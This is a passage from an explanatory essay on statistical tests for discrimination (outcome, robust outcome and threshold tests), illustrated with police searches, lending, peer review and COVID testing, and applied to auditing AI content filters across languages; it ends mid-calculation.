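Knowles and colleagues defend the simple outcome test with a model in which drivers respond to the police. Let u be what a driver gains by carrying drugs undetected, j what the driver loses if caught, and γ the chance of a search. Carrying drugs is worth (1 − γ)u − γj on average, which is zero when

γ = u / (u + j).

Officers want convictions, but searching takes effort, so a search is worthwhile to them only if the chance of finding drugs is at least t, their threshold. If some type of driver, say young men in rented cars, carried drugs more often than t, officers would search every one of them, and carrying drugs would no longer be worthwhile. If they carried drugs less often than t, officers would never search them, and all of them would start carrying drugs. The only stable result is that every type of driver carries drugs with probability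 t. The marginal search is then as likely to succeed as the average search, so the success rate equals the threshold.

In the model, decision rates can also differ without prejudice. Drivers who lose nine times as much from being caught as they gain from carrying drugs stop finding it worthwhile when the chance of a search reaches 10%. Drivers who lose four times as much stop at 20%. The police will search the second group twice as often, but at the same success rate.

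Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) applied the test to 1,590 searches on I-95 in Maryland between January 1995 and January 1999. Officers found drugs in 34% of their searches of Black drivers and 32% of their searches of white drivers, a difference small enough to be chance. They found drugs in 11% of their searches of Hispanic drivers, but there were only 97 of those searches. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. By the same reasoning, the police did seem prejudiced against Hispanic drivers.

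The conclusion about Black drivers depends on the model's assumptions. According to Simoiu and colleagues, Engel and Tillyer replied in 2008 that the model requires drivers and officers to be rational and every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. In *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research*, Engel (2008) rejected the test as a way of identifying prejudice, arguing that police data can't capture everything that leads an officer to search, but she accepted that the test can help to show disparities. Persico and Todd (2008) used the Maryland figures to defend the test in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, published in the same issue.

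Police also never see most of the people who might be carrying drugs, so some drivers may find the risk worth taking even if every officer who sees them will search them. These drivers always carry drugs, so searches of them succeed more often than marginal searches do, and the average success rate again differs from the marginal one. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, Dharmapala allowed for this and for offences of differing severity, and found that the Maryland data were as consistent with prejudice against Black men as with no prejudice.

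Texas traffic stops also provide direct evidence on whether average and marginal searches differ. State highway troopers search about 1% of the drivers they stop for speeding, but some search far more readily than others. *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2021) compares troopers who worked on the same roads at the same times. Those who searched twice as often found contraband twice as often, so the additional searches were about as successful as the rest.

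Knowles and colleagues would predict this, but the cause is apparently different from the one they propose. When Texas sent many more troopers to the border region in 2014, searches increased sharply and the success rate hardly changed, which suggests that searches deter very few people from carrying contraband. Feigenberg and Miller think that troopers can't tell which of the drivers they might search are more likely to be carrying it. If every search is about equally likely to succeed, the marginal search will succeed about as often as the average one.

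### Would people who write prompts or posts adjust?

User behaviour seems unlikely to make the outcome test valid for AI filters. One reason is that a person whose request a chatbot refuses can usually reword it and try again within seconds, so j in the formula for γ is close to zero. With j at zero, γ is u/u, or 100%, so the filter would have to block every attempt before people who want harmful answers stopped trying. At any lower block rate, they all keep trying, and the share of harmful requests doesn't settle at the filter's threshold.

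Penalties can make j larger. A spammer who spends months building a network of accounts loses something when a platform closes them, and may well work out how much spam is worth posting, much as a driver on I-95 might decide whether carrying drugs is worth the risk. But the model also assumes that u is positive for everybody, so that every driver would carry drugs if the police never searched. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean that all users would ask for help with crimes if the filter were switched off. A chemistry student who asks about reaction temperatures has no interest in poisoning anyone, and so isn't weighing the benefits of doing so against the chance of a refusal.

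Drivers in the model choose whether to carry drugs but can't change how suspicious they look. Someone trying to get past a filter can reword a prompt while keeping the same aim, which may move a dangerous request from well above the cut-off to just below it.

An auditor with access to the scores could check whether the equilibrium holds. Knowles and colleagues point out in an appendix that if drivers respond as the model predicts, searches should be equally successful however suspicious the driver looked. If drivers don't respond to the police, searches of more suspicious-looking drivers should succeed more often. For a filter, the auditor would compare blocked requests that scored just above the cut-off with those that scored near the maximum. If a larger share of the high-scoring requests are harmful, as one would expect from any filter with informative scores, the average success rate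 is higher than the rate at the margin.

### What success rates reveal about an AI system

Inframarginality can mislead an auditor who compares the same filter across languages. Suppose the operator of the invented filter from the first section applies its 23% probability threshold in three languages. Harmful requests are rarer in the second language, and the filter is worse at recognising them in the third.

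| | First language | Second language | Third language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Base rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Discriminability (d') | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Decision rate | 12.5% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Success rate | 64% | 53% | 43% |

The operator demands the same amount of evidence in all three languages, although the outcome test would suggest that it demands less in the second than in the first, and less still in the third. Speakers of the third language do get worse treatment, since the filter blocks about 8% of their harmless requests, compared with 5% in the first language. This disparity is caused by a weaker classifier, which the operator would have to improve to fix it.

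The third language also has the smallest gap between success rate and threshold, at 20 points instead of 41. A filter that is better at separating harmful from harmless requests blocks more of the obvious cases that raise the average. So the success rate tends to be a worse guide to the threshold when the filter is better, which is the reverse of the situation in Texas.

Other error rates have the same flaw. Journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had a higher false-alarm rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Its developers replied that its success rates were equal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that neither figure shows whether the two groups face the same standard, because both depend on how risk is distributed in each group. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, police rearrested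 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With risk estimates based on the county's data and a single threshold of 25%, Black defendants had a much higher false-alarm rate, even though the estimates were slightly more accurate for them. Deliberately worsening the estimates for Black defendants until they were barely better than random made the two rates equal.

The outcome test works better on a ranking. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, studied a LinkedIn algorithm that scores job candidates and notifies those above a cut-off. They ranked the candidates by score and compared neighbours. When a woman ranked immediately above a man, the man had the better outcome on average, which shouldn't happen if the algorithm ranks people purely by expected outcome. The scores also confirmed that the algorithm underrated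 men relative to women, so a single score threshold meant a higher probability threshold for men.

Neighbours in a ranking can still differ, so comparing them may miss a small bias, but they should differ less as the list gets longer. Someone who sees only whether a chatbot answered or refused can't make this comparison because they have no ranking.

The same difficulty arises with a single system and no groups to compare. Suppose a platform reports that 90% of the posts its filter removes break the rules. If every removed post had a 0.90 chance of breaking them, the threshold could be just under 90%. If 80% of the removed posts had a 0.95 chance and 20% had a 0.70 chance, the average would still be 0.90, but the threshold would be at most 70%. It could even be as low as 10%, if nine in ten removed posts were close to certain to break the rules and the tenth had only a 0.10 chance. By the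 formula in the first section, a 90% threshold implies that a miss is one-ninth as bad as a false alarm, while a 10% threshold implies that it is nine times as bad.

So the success rates in the European transparency reports don't show which platforms are more cautious about removing posts. X's rate was higher than YouTube's for user content, but X may just remove more posts that obviously break its rules.

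A success rate sets an upper limit on the threshold. If the chance that a post breaks the rules rises with its score, every removed post is at or above the threshold, so their average chance of breaking the rules can't be below it. By the same reasoning, the share of violations among the posts that the filter leaves up sets a lower limit. Of the requests that the invented filter let through, 2.3% were harmful, so its threshold must be between 2.3% and 64%. An auditor who knew the true outcome of all 10,000 requests, but not their scores, could conclude only that the filter treats a miss as between about half as bad and 43 times as bad as a false alarm.

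## Combining success rates with decision rates: the robust outcome test

Decision rates and success rates can each mislead an auditor, but together they sometimes show which of two groups faces the higher threshold. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) call this combined comparison the robust outcome test. They proved that a group with a lower rate of favourable decisions and a higher success rate must face the higher threshold, provided that the two groups' risk distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Under that condition, if a bank approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants, and its Black borrowers repay more often, it must be holding Black applicants to a higher threshold. For unwelcome decisions, such as searches and refusals, the pattern that indicates worse treatment is reversed: a group that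 police search more often, and with less success, faces the lower threshold.

The test requires only two percentages for each group. It uses no information about individuals, so it avoids the omitted-variable bias that affects benchmark tests.

### The monotone likelihood ratio property

Agreement between the two tests isn't enough by itself. In the second situation of the red and blue drivers example, both tests pointed to red drivers, but the blue drivers, whose risks were more spread out, faced the lower threshold. The monotone likelihood ratio property rules out cases like this.

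Suppose we sort loan applicants by their chance of repaying (10%, 20%, 30% and so on) and calculate what share of the applicants at each level belongs to group 1. The property holds if this share only rises or only falls as the chance of repaying increases. It fails if group 1's chances are much more spread out than group 0's, because group 1 will then be overrepresented among both the applicants least likely to repay and those most likely to, so its share will fall and later rise.

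Formally, let R be an applicant's chance of repaying given everything the bank knows, and let f₀(r) and f₁(r) be the densities of R in the two groups. The property holds if the likelihood ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r) is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction as r increases. If p is group 1's share of all applicants, then

Pr(group 1 | R = r) = p f₁(r) / [p f₁(r) + (1 − p) f₀(r)].

This share rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

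Two different bell curves have the property only if their standard deviations are equal. Two different beta distributions, curves that statisticians often use for probabilities, have it only if they cross exactly once. In practice, this roughly means the bank must find it equally hard to tell good risks from bad ones in both groups.

### Why one of the two tests must be right

The proof uses two consequences of the property. For any cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above it. Among people above the cut-off, that group also has at least as high an average chance of repaying.

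Suppose that group 1 has the lower decision rate and the higher success rate, but its threshold is no higher than group 0's. This leads to a contradiction whichever group has the higher base rate.

- If group 1 has the higher base rate, then at group 0's threshold the bank would approve at least as large a share of group 1 as of group 0. Group 1's actual threshold is the same or lower, which can only add approvals. So group 1 can't have the lower decision rate.
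- If group 0 has the higher base rate, then at group 0's threshold the borrowers in group 1 would repay no more often than those in group 0. Lowering group 1's threshold adds riskier borrowers, which can only reduce its success rate. So group 1 can't have the higher success rate.

At least one of the two tests therefore gives the correct direction. The auditor doesn't know which one, but when the two agree, the direction they give is correct.

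In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel extend the proof to decision-makers who apply their thresholds imprecisely. For example, a loan officer's chance of approving an applicant may rise along an S-shaped curve instead of jumping from 0% to 100%, as long as the curve is equally steep for both groups. This is useful for auditing chatbots, which may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next.

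### Two lending examples

In Gaebler and Goel's first example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among borrowers, 71% of the blue group and 64% of the red group repay, so the outcome test wrongly indicates a higher threshold for blue applicants. But blue applicants also get loans more often, so the benchmark test indicates a higher threshold for red applicants. Because the two tests disagree, the robust outcome test is inconclusive, which is the correct result when both groups face the same threshold.

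The second example also has a single threshold of 50%. The bank lends to 50% of red applicants and 38% of blue applicants. Among borrowers, 62% of the red group and 67% of the blue group repay. Because blue applicants get loans less often and repay more often, the robust outcome test wrongly indicates that they face a higher threshold. The test fails because the blue group's chances of repaying are more spread out, as the blue drivers' risks were.

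### How often the property holds

Gaebler and Goel looked for the property in four sets of real data. They estimated the risk of default for 130,000 applicants to an online lender, the risk of rearrest for about 11,000 defendants in Florida, the risk of carrying a weapon in about 1.1 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, and the chance of passing the bar exam for about 23,000 American law students. They sorted the people in each dataset into ten bands by these estimates. In every dataset, the ratio of Black to white people generally rose or generally fell from one band to the next, and so did the ratio of Hispanic to white people, though not perfectly.

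These risks are only estimates, because the lender and the police had outcomes for only some cases and the statistical models lacked some of the information the decision-makers had. If loan officers know more about applicants from one group, they can better separate good risks from bad ones in that group, and a model without that information won't capture the difference in spread.

To find out how much small departures from the property matter, Gaebler and Goel simulated decisions using the estimated risks. They set each group's threshold at every percentile in turn, so they knew which group faced the higher one. When the robust outcome test indicated a double standard, it was nearly always right about the direction, and when the thresholds were equal, it was almost always inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that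 the simulated decision-makers had favoured. But the simulation covers only departures as mild as those in the four datasets, and the second lending example shows the effect of a larger one.

### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. It indicated that 33 of the agencies searched Black people on weaker evidence than white people, and that 32 did the same to Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

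The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, indicated that officers in about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel find this implausible because it conflicts with many earlier studies of police discrimination. That conflict is a good reason to doubt the ordinary test, but it doesn't independently confirm the robust one. Gaebler and Goel also couldn't check the property in California, because officers there record many details only when they carry out a search. They relied instead on the similar data from New York.

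With fewer cases, an auditor has to allow for chance in both comparisons. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each difference separately and using the larger of the two p-values, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on the other. Even then, the test indicates only which threshold is higher, not by how much.

### When the two tests disagree

An inconclusive result is not evidence that the thresholds are equal. The group with the higher base rate tends to have both the higher decision rate and the higher success rate, and only a large difference in thresholds changes this pattern. In the simulation, the law school data had the biggest gaps between base rates and produced the most inconclusive results.

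The test can miss a large difference in thresholds, as the invented filter from the first section shows. In the first language, where 10% of requests are harmful and the threshold is 23%, the filter blocks 12.5% of requests with a success rate of 64%. It separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in the second language, but only 2% of requests there are harmful. If the operator sets the second language's threshold at 2%, the filter blocks 12.1% of requests with a success rate of 15%. Both figures are lower than in the first language, so the test is inconclusive. Yet the operator is treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm in the second language and only about three times as bad in the first. The test would be inconclusive for any threshold in the second language between 2% and about 33%.

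### Borderline papers at a conference

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026), a study of peer review, shows how the test works on a decision with many possible outcomes. It uses the records of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair decides the close cases. From 31,711 submissions between 2019 and 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues selected 10,416 with average scores within half a standard deviation of the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance.

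They first compared acceptance rates at equal reviewer scores. Papers with no author from a top-25 institution were accepted less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 in the other. Neither gap could be distinguished from chance in a strict test that shuffled the prestige labels at random. But the gap reappeared in the 2026 submissions, at 2.8 points, and passed the same test.

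If area chairs held these papers to a higher threshold, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards, since a stricter threshold turns away better papers. Ibrahim and colleagues measured citations, two kinds of novelty, how far a paper displaced earlier work, and where rejected papers eventually appeared. They preregistered 27 comparisons covering prestige, country and gender, and none gave the combination of results that would indicate a higher threshold. Accepted papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations than other accepted papers.

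The comparison by country shows why it is useful to require both tests to agree. Accepted papers from outside the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries received more citations than other accepted papers with the same scores. The outcome test alone would have indicated that papers from outside these countries faced a higher threshold. But area chairs had accepted such papers slightly more often than others with equal scores, so the two tests disagreed.

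Ibrahim and colleagues say their result is not an exoneration. Papers from well-known institutions may attract citations because of the institutions' fame, which would hide a higher threshold for everyone else. The prestige gap was also 3.4 points among papers whose authors had posted a public draft before the decision, but only 0.2 points among the rest, so area chairs may have used the authors' institutions to judge quality. If prestige predicts quality accurately, a chair who uses it still applies one threshold to every paper's expected quality, so the test can't detect this use of prestige, even though anonymous review is supposed to prevent it.

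The theorem doesn't strictly cover this study, because it concerns overall acceptance rates, not rates at equal scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found that reviewer scores were equally spread among borderline papers from more and less prestigious institutions, but the borderline band is so narrow that the spreads could hardly have differed. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that area chairs can judge both kinds of paper equally well, which the property depends on.

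### Filters that work better in some languages

For an AI filter, the property mostly depends on whether the filter separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in both groups. In the bell-curve model behind the invented filter, this is exactly what it requires. Let π be the base rate in a language, r the chance that a request is harmful, and s = ln(r/(1 − r)) the log-odds. The density of s is

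(1 − π)/(1 − r) × N(s),

where N is a bell curve with mean ln(π/(1 − π)) − d'²/2 and standard deviation d'. In the likelihood ratio for two languages, the factor 1/(1 − r) cancels and leaves a constant times the ratio of two bell curves. That ratio is monotonic only if the curves have the same standard deviation, so the filter must have the same d' in both languages. The base rates can differ.

The filter's third language violates this condition because its d' is 1.5 instead of 2.5. At a threshold of 23%, the error happens to be hidden because the first and third languages have almost identical decision rates. But suppose the operator considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm and lowers the threshold to 9% for both languages.

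| | First language | Third language |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 9% | 9% |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% |
| Discriminability (d') | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Decision rate | 19% | 30% |
| Success rate | 47% | 26% |

The filter now blocks more requests in the third language, and a smaller share of those blocks is warranted, so the robust outcome test wrongly indicates a lower threshold there. The same error occurs at any shared threshold below about 22%. Operators trying to prevent serious harm will often choose thresholds in that range.

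Differences of this kind are common in real filters. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. More capable systems were better at separating harmful from harmless text in nine of the languages, but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The harmful and harmless texts were deliberately similar, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the larger version of its filter had high rates of both false alarms and misses in Southeast Asian languages. Moving a threshold lowers one of these rates while raising the other, so a threshold alone can't explain why both are high.

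The weakness that breaks the property can also create a real double standard. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, studied 25 models that give a probability for each possible answer, on tasks that included content safety. A confidence cut-off that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave only 90% in Tamil. So one score threshold amounted to two probability thresholds, which Gaebler and Goel would count as discrimination even if nobody intended it. But the models' confidence was also less reliable in Tamil for telling right answers from wrong ones. An auditor using the robust outcome test on such a system would therefore be looking for a real difference in thresholds under conditions that can produce a false one.

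An auditor can still use some of the results, because in the bell-curve model the test can wrongly indicate a lower threshold only for the language in which the filter is worse. If a better filter blocks more requests at the same threshold, it does so because it identifies more of them as high-risk, which also raises its success rate. So if a filter is better in English than in Tamil, but blocks English requests more often and with less success, the auditor can conclude that English speakers face the lower threshold. The opposite result could come from poor discriminability in Tamil alone, so the auditor needs to measure d' in both languages, using test cases with known answers, before interpreting that result.

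The test also needs decision rates, which outsiders can't get from the European database of moderation decisions.

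## Estimating thresholds with a statistical model: the threshold test

The robust outcome test can indicate which of two groups faces the higher threshold, but it can't estimate either threshold, and it is often inconclusive. Simoiu and colleagues developed a Bayesian model, the threshold test, that estimates every group's threshold. It uses the same decision rates and success rates, and it gives an answer even when the two rates support opposite conclusions about which group faces the higher threshold. But the auditor has to assume a good deal about how risk varies within and between groups.

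### The model

The model describes each traffic stop in three steps.

1. The officer takes in everything visible and arrives at a probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. The model treats p as a random draw from a beta distribution, with a separate distribution for each combination of racial group r and police department d.
2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t_rd, the threshold that department d applies to group r.
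3. If the officer searches, the search succeeds with probability p.

Two parameters determine each beta distribution. The mean, φ_rd, is the share of stopped drivers who are carrying contraband. The other, λ_rd, controls how closely the drivers' chances of carrying contraband cluster around the mean, with higher values giving a tighter cluster. The decision rate is Pr(p ≥ t_rd), the share of the distribution at or above the threshold, and the success rate is E[p | p ≥ t_rd], the average chance among those drivers. As with the outcome test, the auditor doesn't need a record of what the officer saw.

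A computer starts with loose prior assumptions about which parameter values are plausible, then looks for combinations that would produce rates like the observed ones. It collects thousands of these combinations and reports the average threshold with a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true threshold if the model is right.

### Why one department is not enough

With only one department, the auditor has the same problem as with the red and blue drivers, because two observed rates can't fix three unknowns (here φ, λ and t). The auditor can't tell which of two thresholds is lower, or how high either one is. The invented filter from the first section blocks 12.5% of requests with a success rate of 64%, and every row below fits both figures under the bell-curve model.

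| Base rate | Discriminability (d') | Probability threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 3.2 | 10% | about 9 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 23% | about 3 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 39% | about 1.5 |

A Bayesian model would still print a threshold and an interval for this filter, but the priors would have chosen among the rows. To let the data do more of the work, Simoiu and colleagues assume that each risk distribution combines a group effect and a department effect:

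logit(φ_rd) = φ_r + φ_d

ln(λ_rd) = λ_r + λ_d

Here logit(φ) is the log-odds of φ. If stopped drivers in one group have twice the odds of carrying contraband as those in another group in one town, the model requires them to have twice the odds in every town. For example, the two groups' rates could be about 4% and 2% in one town and 18% and 10% in another. The thresholds can still differ across groups and towns.

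With R groups and D departments, the records give 2DR observed rates. The additive assumption reduces the number of unknowns from 3DR to 2(D + R − 1) + DR. For three groups and five departments, that is a reduction from 45 to 29, just below the 30 observed rates. With only two groups, the unknowns always outnumber the rates by two, however many departments there are (402 against 400 for 100 departments). An auditor comparing English with Tamil would therefore still rely partly on the priors.

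The priors also assume that departments resemble one another. This pulls the estimates for a department with few stops towards the state average, which is sensible if the department is typical.

### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014. They left out the state patrol, whose officers search far less often than local police.

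| Drivers | Decision rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

By the cost formula, officers acted as if missing contraband were about six times as bad as a fruitless search when the driver was white, and about 13 times as bad when the driver was Black. It would be hard to infer a gap that large from the success rates alone, which were 32% for white drivers and 29% for Black drivers.

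For Asian drivers, the outcome test indicated discrimination because searches of them succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, but the estimated thresholds for the two groups were close and their intervals overlapped. For Black drivers, the benchmark and outcome tests gave conflicting results in 42 of the 100 departments, where the robust outcome test would have been inconclusive. The threshold test estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

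Raleigh is one of the departments where the tests conflict. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests the opposite. It estimates that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, and white drivers when it was above 9%. Under the test's estimates, searches of Black drivers still succeeded more often because the share of drivers with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband was four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers.

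Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell which test is right about Raleigh. Their best evidence, which the model did not use, is that stops of Black drivers there were three times as likely to lead to a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband. Searches on that ground succeed 52% of the time. They also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research, but this is weaker support because a new method should be able to do that.

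They ran several further checks:

- **Fit.** The model reproduced the departments' search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and their success rates to within about 2.9. A good fit is necessary, but very different thresholds can fit the same rates, as the filter example shows.
- **Uneven thresholds.** Officers don't all apply the same standard, so Simoiu and colleagues generated artificial stops in which the threshold varied at random, with a standard deviation of up to five points. The gap between groups persisted. The artificial risks came from the fitted model, however, so the beta shape was correct by construction.
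- **Subsets.** Black and Hispanic drivers faced lower thresholds than white drivers in every year, and at every time of day, age and gender examined.
- **Legal standards.** Some searches, such as those of people on probation, legally require less suspicion. Counting only searches that required probable cause raised the thresholds to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The gap survived, but its size evidently depends a lot on which searches count.
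- **Placebos.** When Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the thresholds hardly differed. So the model doesn't invent gaps between groups with nearly identical risks, though the difficult case is groups whose risks differ.

It was impossible to tell from the data whether officers suspected some groups of more serious offences. An officer might reasonably search for cocaine on weaker evidence than for marijuana. If officers suspected Black drivers of carrying cocaine more often, the test would indicate a racial double standard even if officers applied the same threshold for each drug to all drivers.

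### A faster version, and COVID-19 testing

In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) applied the threshold test to more than 60 million state patrol stops in 20 states. They found a lower threshold for searching Black and Hispanic drivers than white drivers. The model was so slow that they had to fit it one state at a time.

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, sped up the threshold test by replacing the beta distribution with what they call a discriminant distribution. They assume that signals from guilty and innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width, and they convert each signal into a probability of guilt. The invented filter uses the same model, whose two parameters are the base rate and d'. The widths have to be equal because otherwise a stronger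 signal could sometimes mean a lower probability of guilt.

The new version took 42 seconds to estimate the thresholds for frisking people, using data on 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2012. The old version took 5,977 seconds. The speed is useful mainly because each application needs dozens of repeat runs as checks. The paper's experiments took less than a day and would have taken about two months with beta distributions.

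Pierson and colleagues also adapted the test to officers' decisions to stop pedestrians. Nobody records the people officers don't stop, so they assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter everyone in a precinct and took each precinct's racial make-up from the census. Among 723,000 stops for suspected weapons, the estimated thresholds were roughly 6% for white pedestrians, 2% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1% for Black pedestrians. Because the racial make-up of pedestrians on a street may differ from that of its residents, they also tried white shares from half to double the census figure. No group's threshold changed by more than half a percentage point.

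This version could help with the European database of moderation decisions, which likewise lists only the cases where platforms acted. An auditor would need an outside estimate of how a platform's posts divide between languages and would have to find out which of the listed removals were correct.

*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (Pierson, 2020) applies the method to something people want, a COVID-19 test. A higher threshold means that members of a group have to be at greater risk of infection before they are tested. Using counts from Indiana's counties up to August 16, 2020, Pierson estimated thresholds of 10% for Hispanic residents, 4% for Black residents and 3% for white residents. Because one person can have several tests, the number of tests can exceed the population, so the model treats it as a Poisson count.

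In the typical county, about half of the records lacked the person's ethnicity. Pierson handled the gaps in three ways and fitted two statistical models with each. The order of the groups was the same in all six analyses, but the Hispanic threshold ranged from 10% to 17%. An auditor could be fairly comfortable relying on the order, but the number of needless tests judged as bad as one missed infection could be anything from about five to nine.

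### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of the main critics of the threshold test helped develop it. Gaebler and Goel describe it as sensitive to the exact form of the model and note that the data alone don't identify its estimates. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, make the same objection and add that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to use properly.

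The developers have responded by running checks, the most relevant of which compares versions of the test that use different distributions. In New York, the beta and discriminant versions gave frisk thresholds with a correlation of 0.95, so the choice between those two shapes mattered little. But discriminant distributions can approximate many beta distributions moderately well, so this was a weak check. Chatbot traffic may contain clumps that neither shape can reproduce, such as thousands of copies of one prompt written to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Both versions also make the additive assumption, so comparing them doesn't test it.

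In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) used New York stops from evening hours that are light in summer and dark in winter. Darkness makes it harder for officers to see a pedestrian's race, but Yuan and Ye assume it shouldn't much change how likely people are to carry weapons. When they fitted the standard test separately to daylight and darkness, it produced sharply different risk distributions for the same racial group. If that assumption is right, part of the estimated difference in risk was actually a change in officers' decisions.

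Their remedy is to fit one risk distribution per group to both conditions and let only the threshold change, provided it isn't higher in darkness. In a simulation with 50 precincts, this version detected more of the truly biased precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the standard test's more accurate thresholds to overfitting. The new version's threshold estimates are still disappointing, because the simulated data met its assumptions. It is probably not yet an improvement for an auditor who wants to know the level of a threshold.

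An auditor can also make weaker assumptions and accept a range of possible thresholds. In *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, Shea (2023) lets an officer's threshold vary from stop to stop and evaluates each officer separately. The method needs a factor, such as the hour of the stop, that changes which drivers the officer meets but not the officer's willingness to search. It finds every pattern of thresholds consistent with the records and counts an officer as biased only if no single pattern could fit both white and minority drivers. Six of 50 officers in Nashville failed this test. This doesn't show that the other 44 were fair, because the ranges may have been too wide to reveal bias.

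### Estimating risk from individual records

With detailed records, an auditor can estimate each person's risk directly, without guessing the shape of the risk distribution. In a method they call risk-adjusted regression, Jung and colleagues first train a model on records of the people officers frisked, to predict from the recorded circumstances whether a frisk will find a weapon. They then use the model to estimate the risk of everyone officers stopped, and compare how often officers frisked people of different races at the same estimated risk. Finally, they calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

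This approach requires the person's group, the information available to the decision-maker and the decision for every case, plus the outcome for cases where the system acted. The estimates for people whom officers didn't frisk depend on what Jung and colleagues call ignorability, the same assumption that lets approved loan applicants stand in for rejected ones with identical records.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million New York stops. Before any adjustment, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times white pedestrians' odds of being frisked. Controlling for everything on the stop form reduced the ratio to 1.2, but controlling only for estimated risk raised it to about 2. The form included "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which hardly predicted weapons, so controlling for them hid part of the disparity. The disparity would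 remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

This method measures unequal treatment at equal risk rather than a threshold, and the New York results give reason to doubt that officers applied a clear threshold. Officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk pedestrians, whereas the threshold test assumes that they frisk nobody below the cut-off and everybody above it. Some of the mismatch may come from things officers saw but didn't write down. But Pierson and colleagues found in simulations that the more a threshold varies from case to case, the further the test underestimates it, so their New York threshold estimates may well be too low. The test would also underestimate the threshold of a chatbot that refuses inconsistently.

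### What an AI auditor would use in place of departments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a threshold test of an AI system. Yuan and Ye suggest comparing a model's decisions on prompts with less context and prompts with more, instead of comparing decisions made in daylight and in darkness, but they haven't tried it.

An auditor comparing languages would need to replace the police departments with another grouping, such as region, policy area, model version or product surface (for example, a company's own app and the service it sells to developers). The additive assumption requires the languages to differ in the same way in every group. This seems unlikely across policy areas. Recognising hate speech depends on slang, so a filter may be much worse at it in Tamil than in English, yet almost equally good in both at recognising malicious code. Policy areas also raise the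 same problem as cocaine and marijuana, because an operator may rightly block on weaker evidence for biological weapons than for insults. The additive assumption fails across model versions if retraining helps one language more than another, and across product surfaces if, say, the English requests from developers are mostly about code while the Tamil ones are not.

Regions that share a language and a model look more promising. The auditor can assume more there than Simoiu and colleagues could, because an operator may well run one classifier with one score threshold everywhere, whereas police departments set their own standards. Let h be the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. In a region where the base rate of harmful requests is π, warranted blocks make up πh of all requests and false alarms make up (1 − π)f. Dividing the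 first by h and the second by f gives π and 1 − π, which add up to 1.

In the invented filter's home region, warranted blocks are 8% of requests and false alarms are 4.5%. In a second region they are 1.6% and 4.9%. So

0.08/h + 0.045/f = 1

0.016/h + 0.049/f = 1

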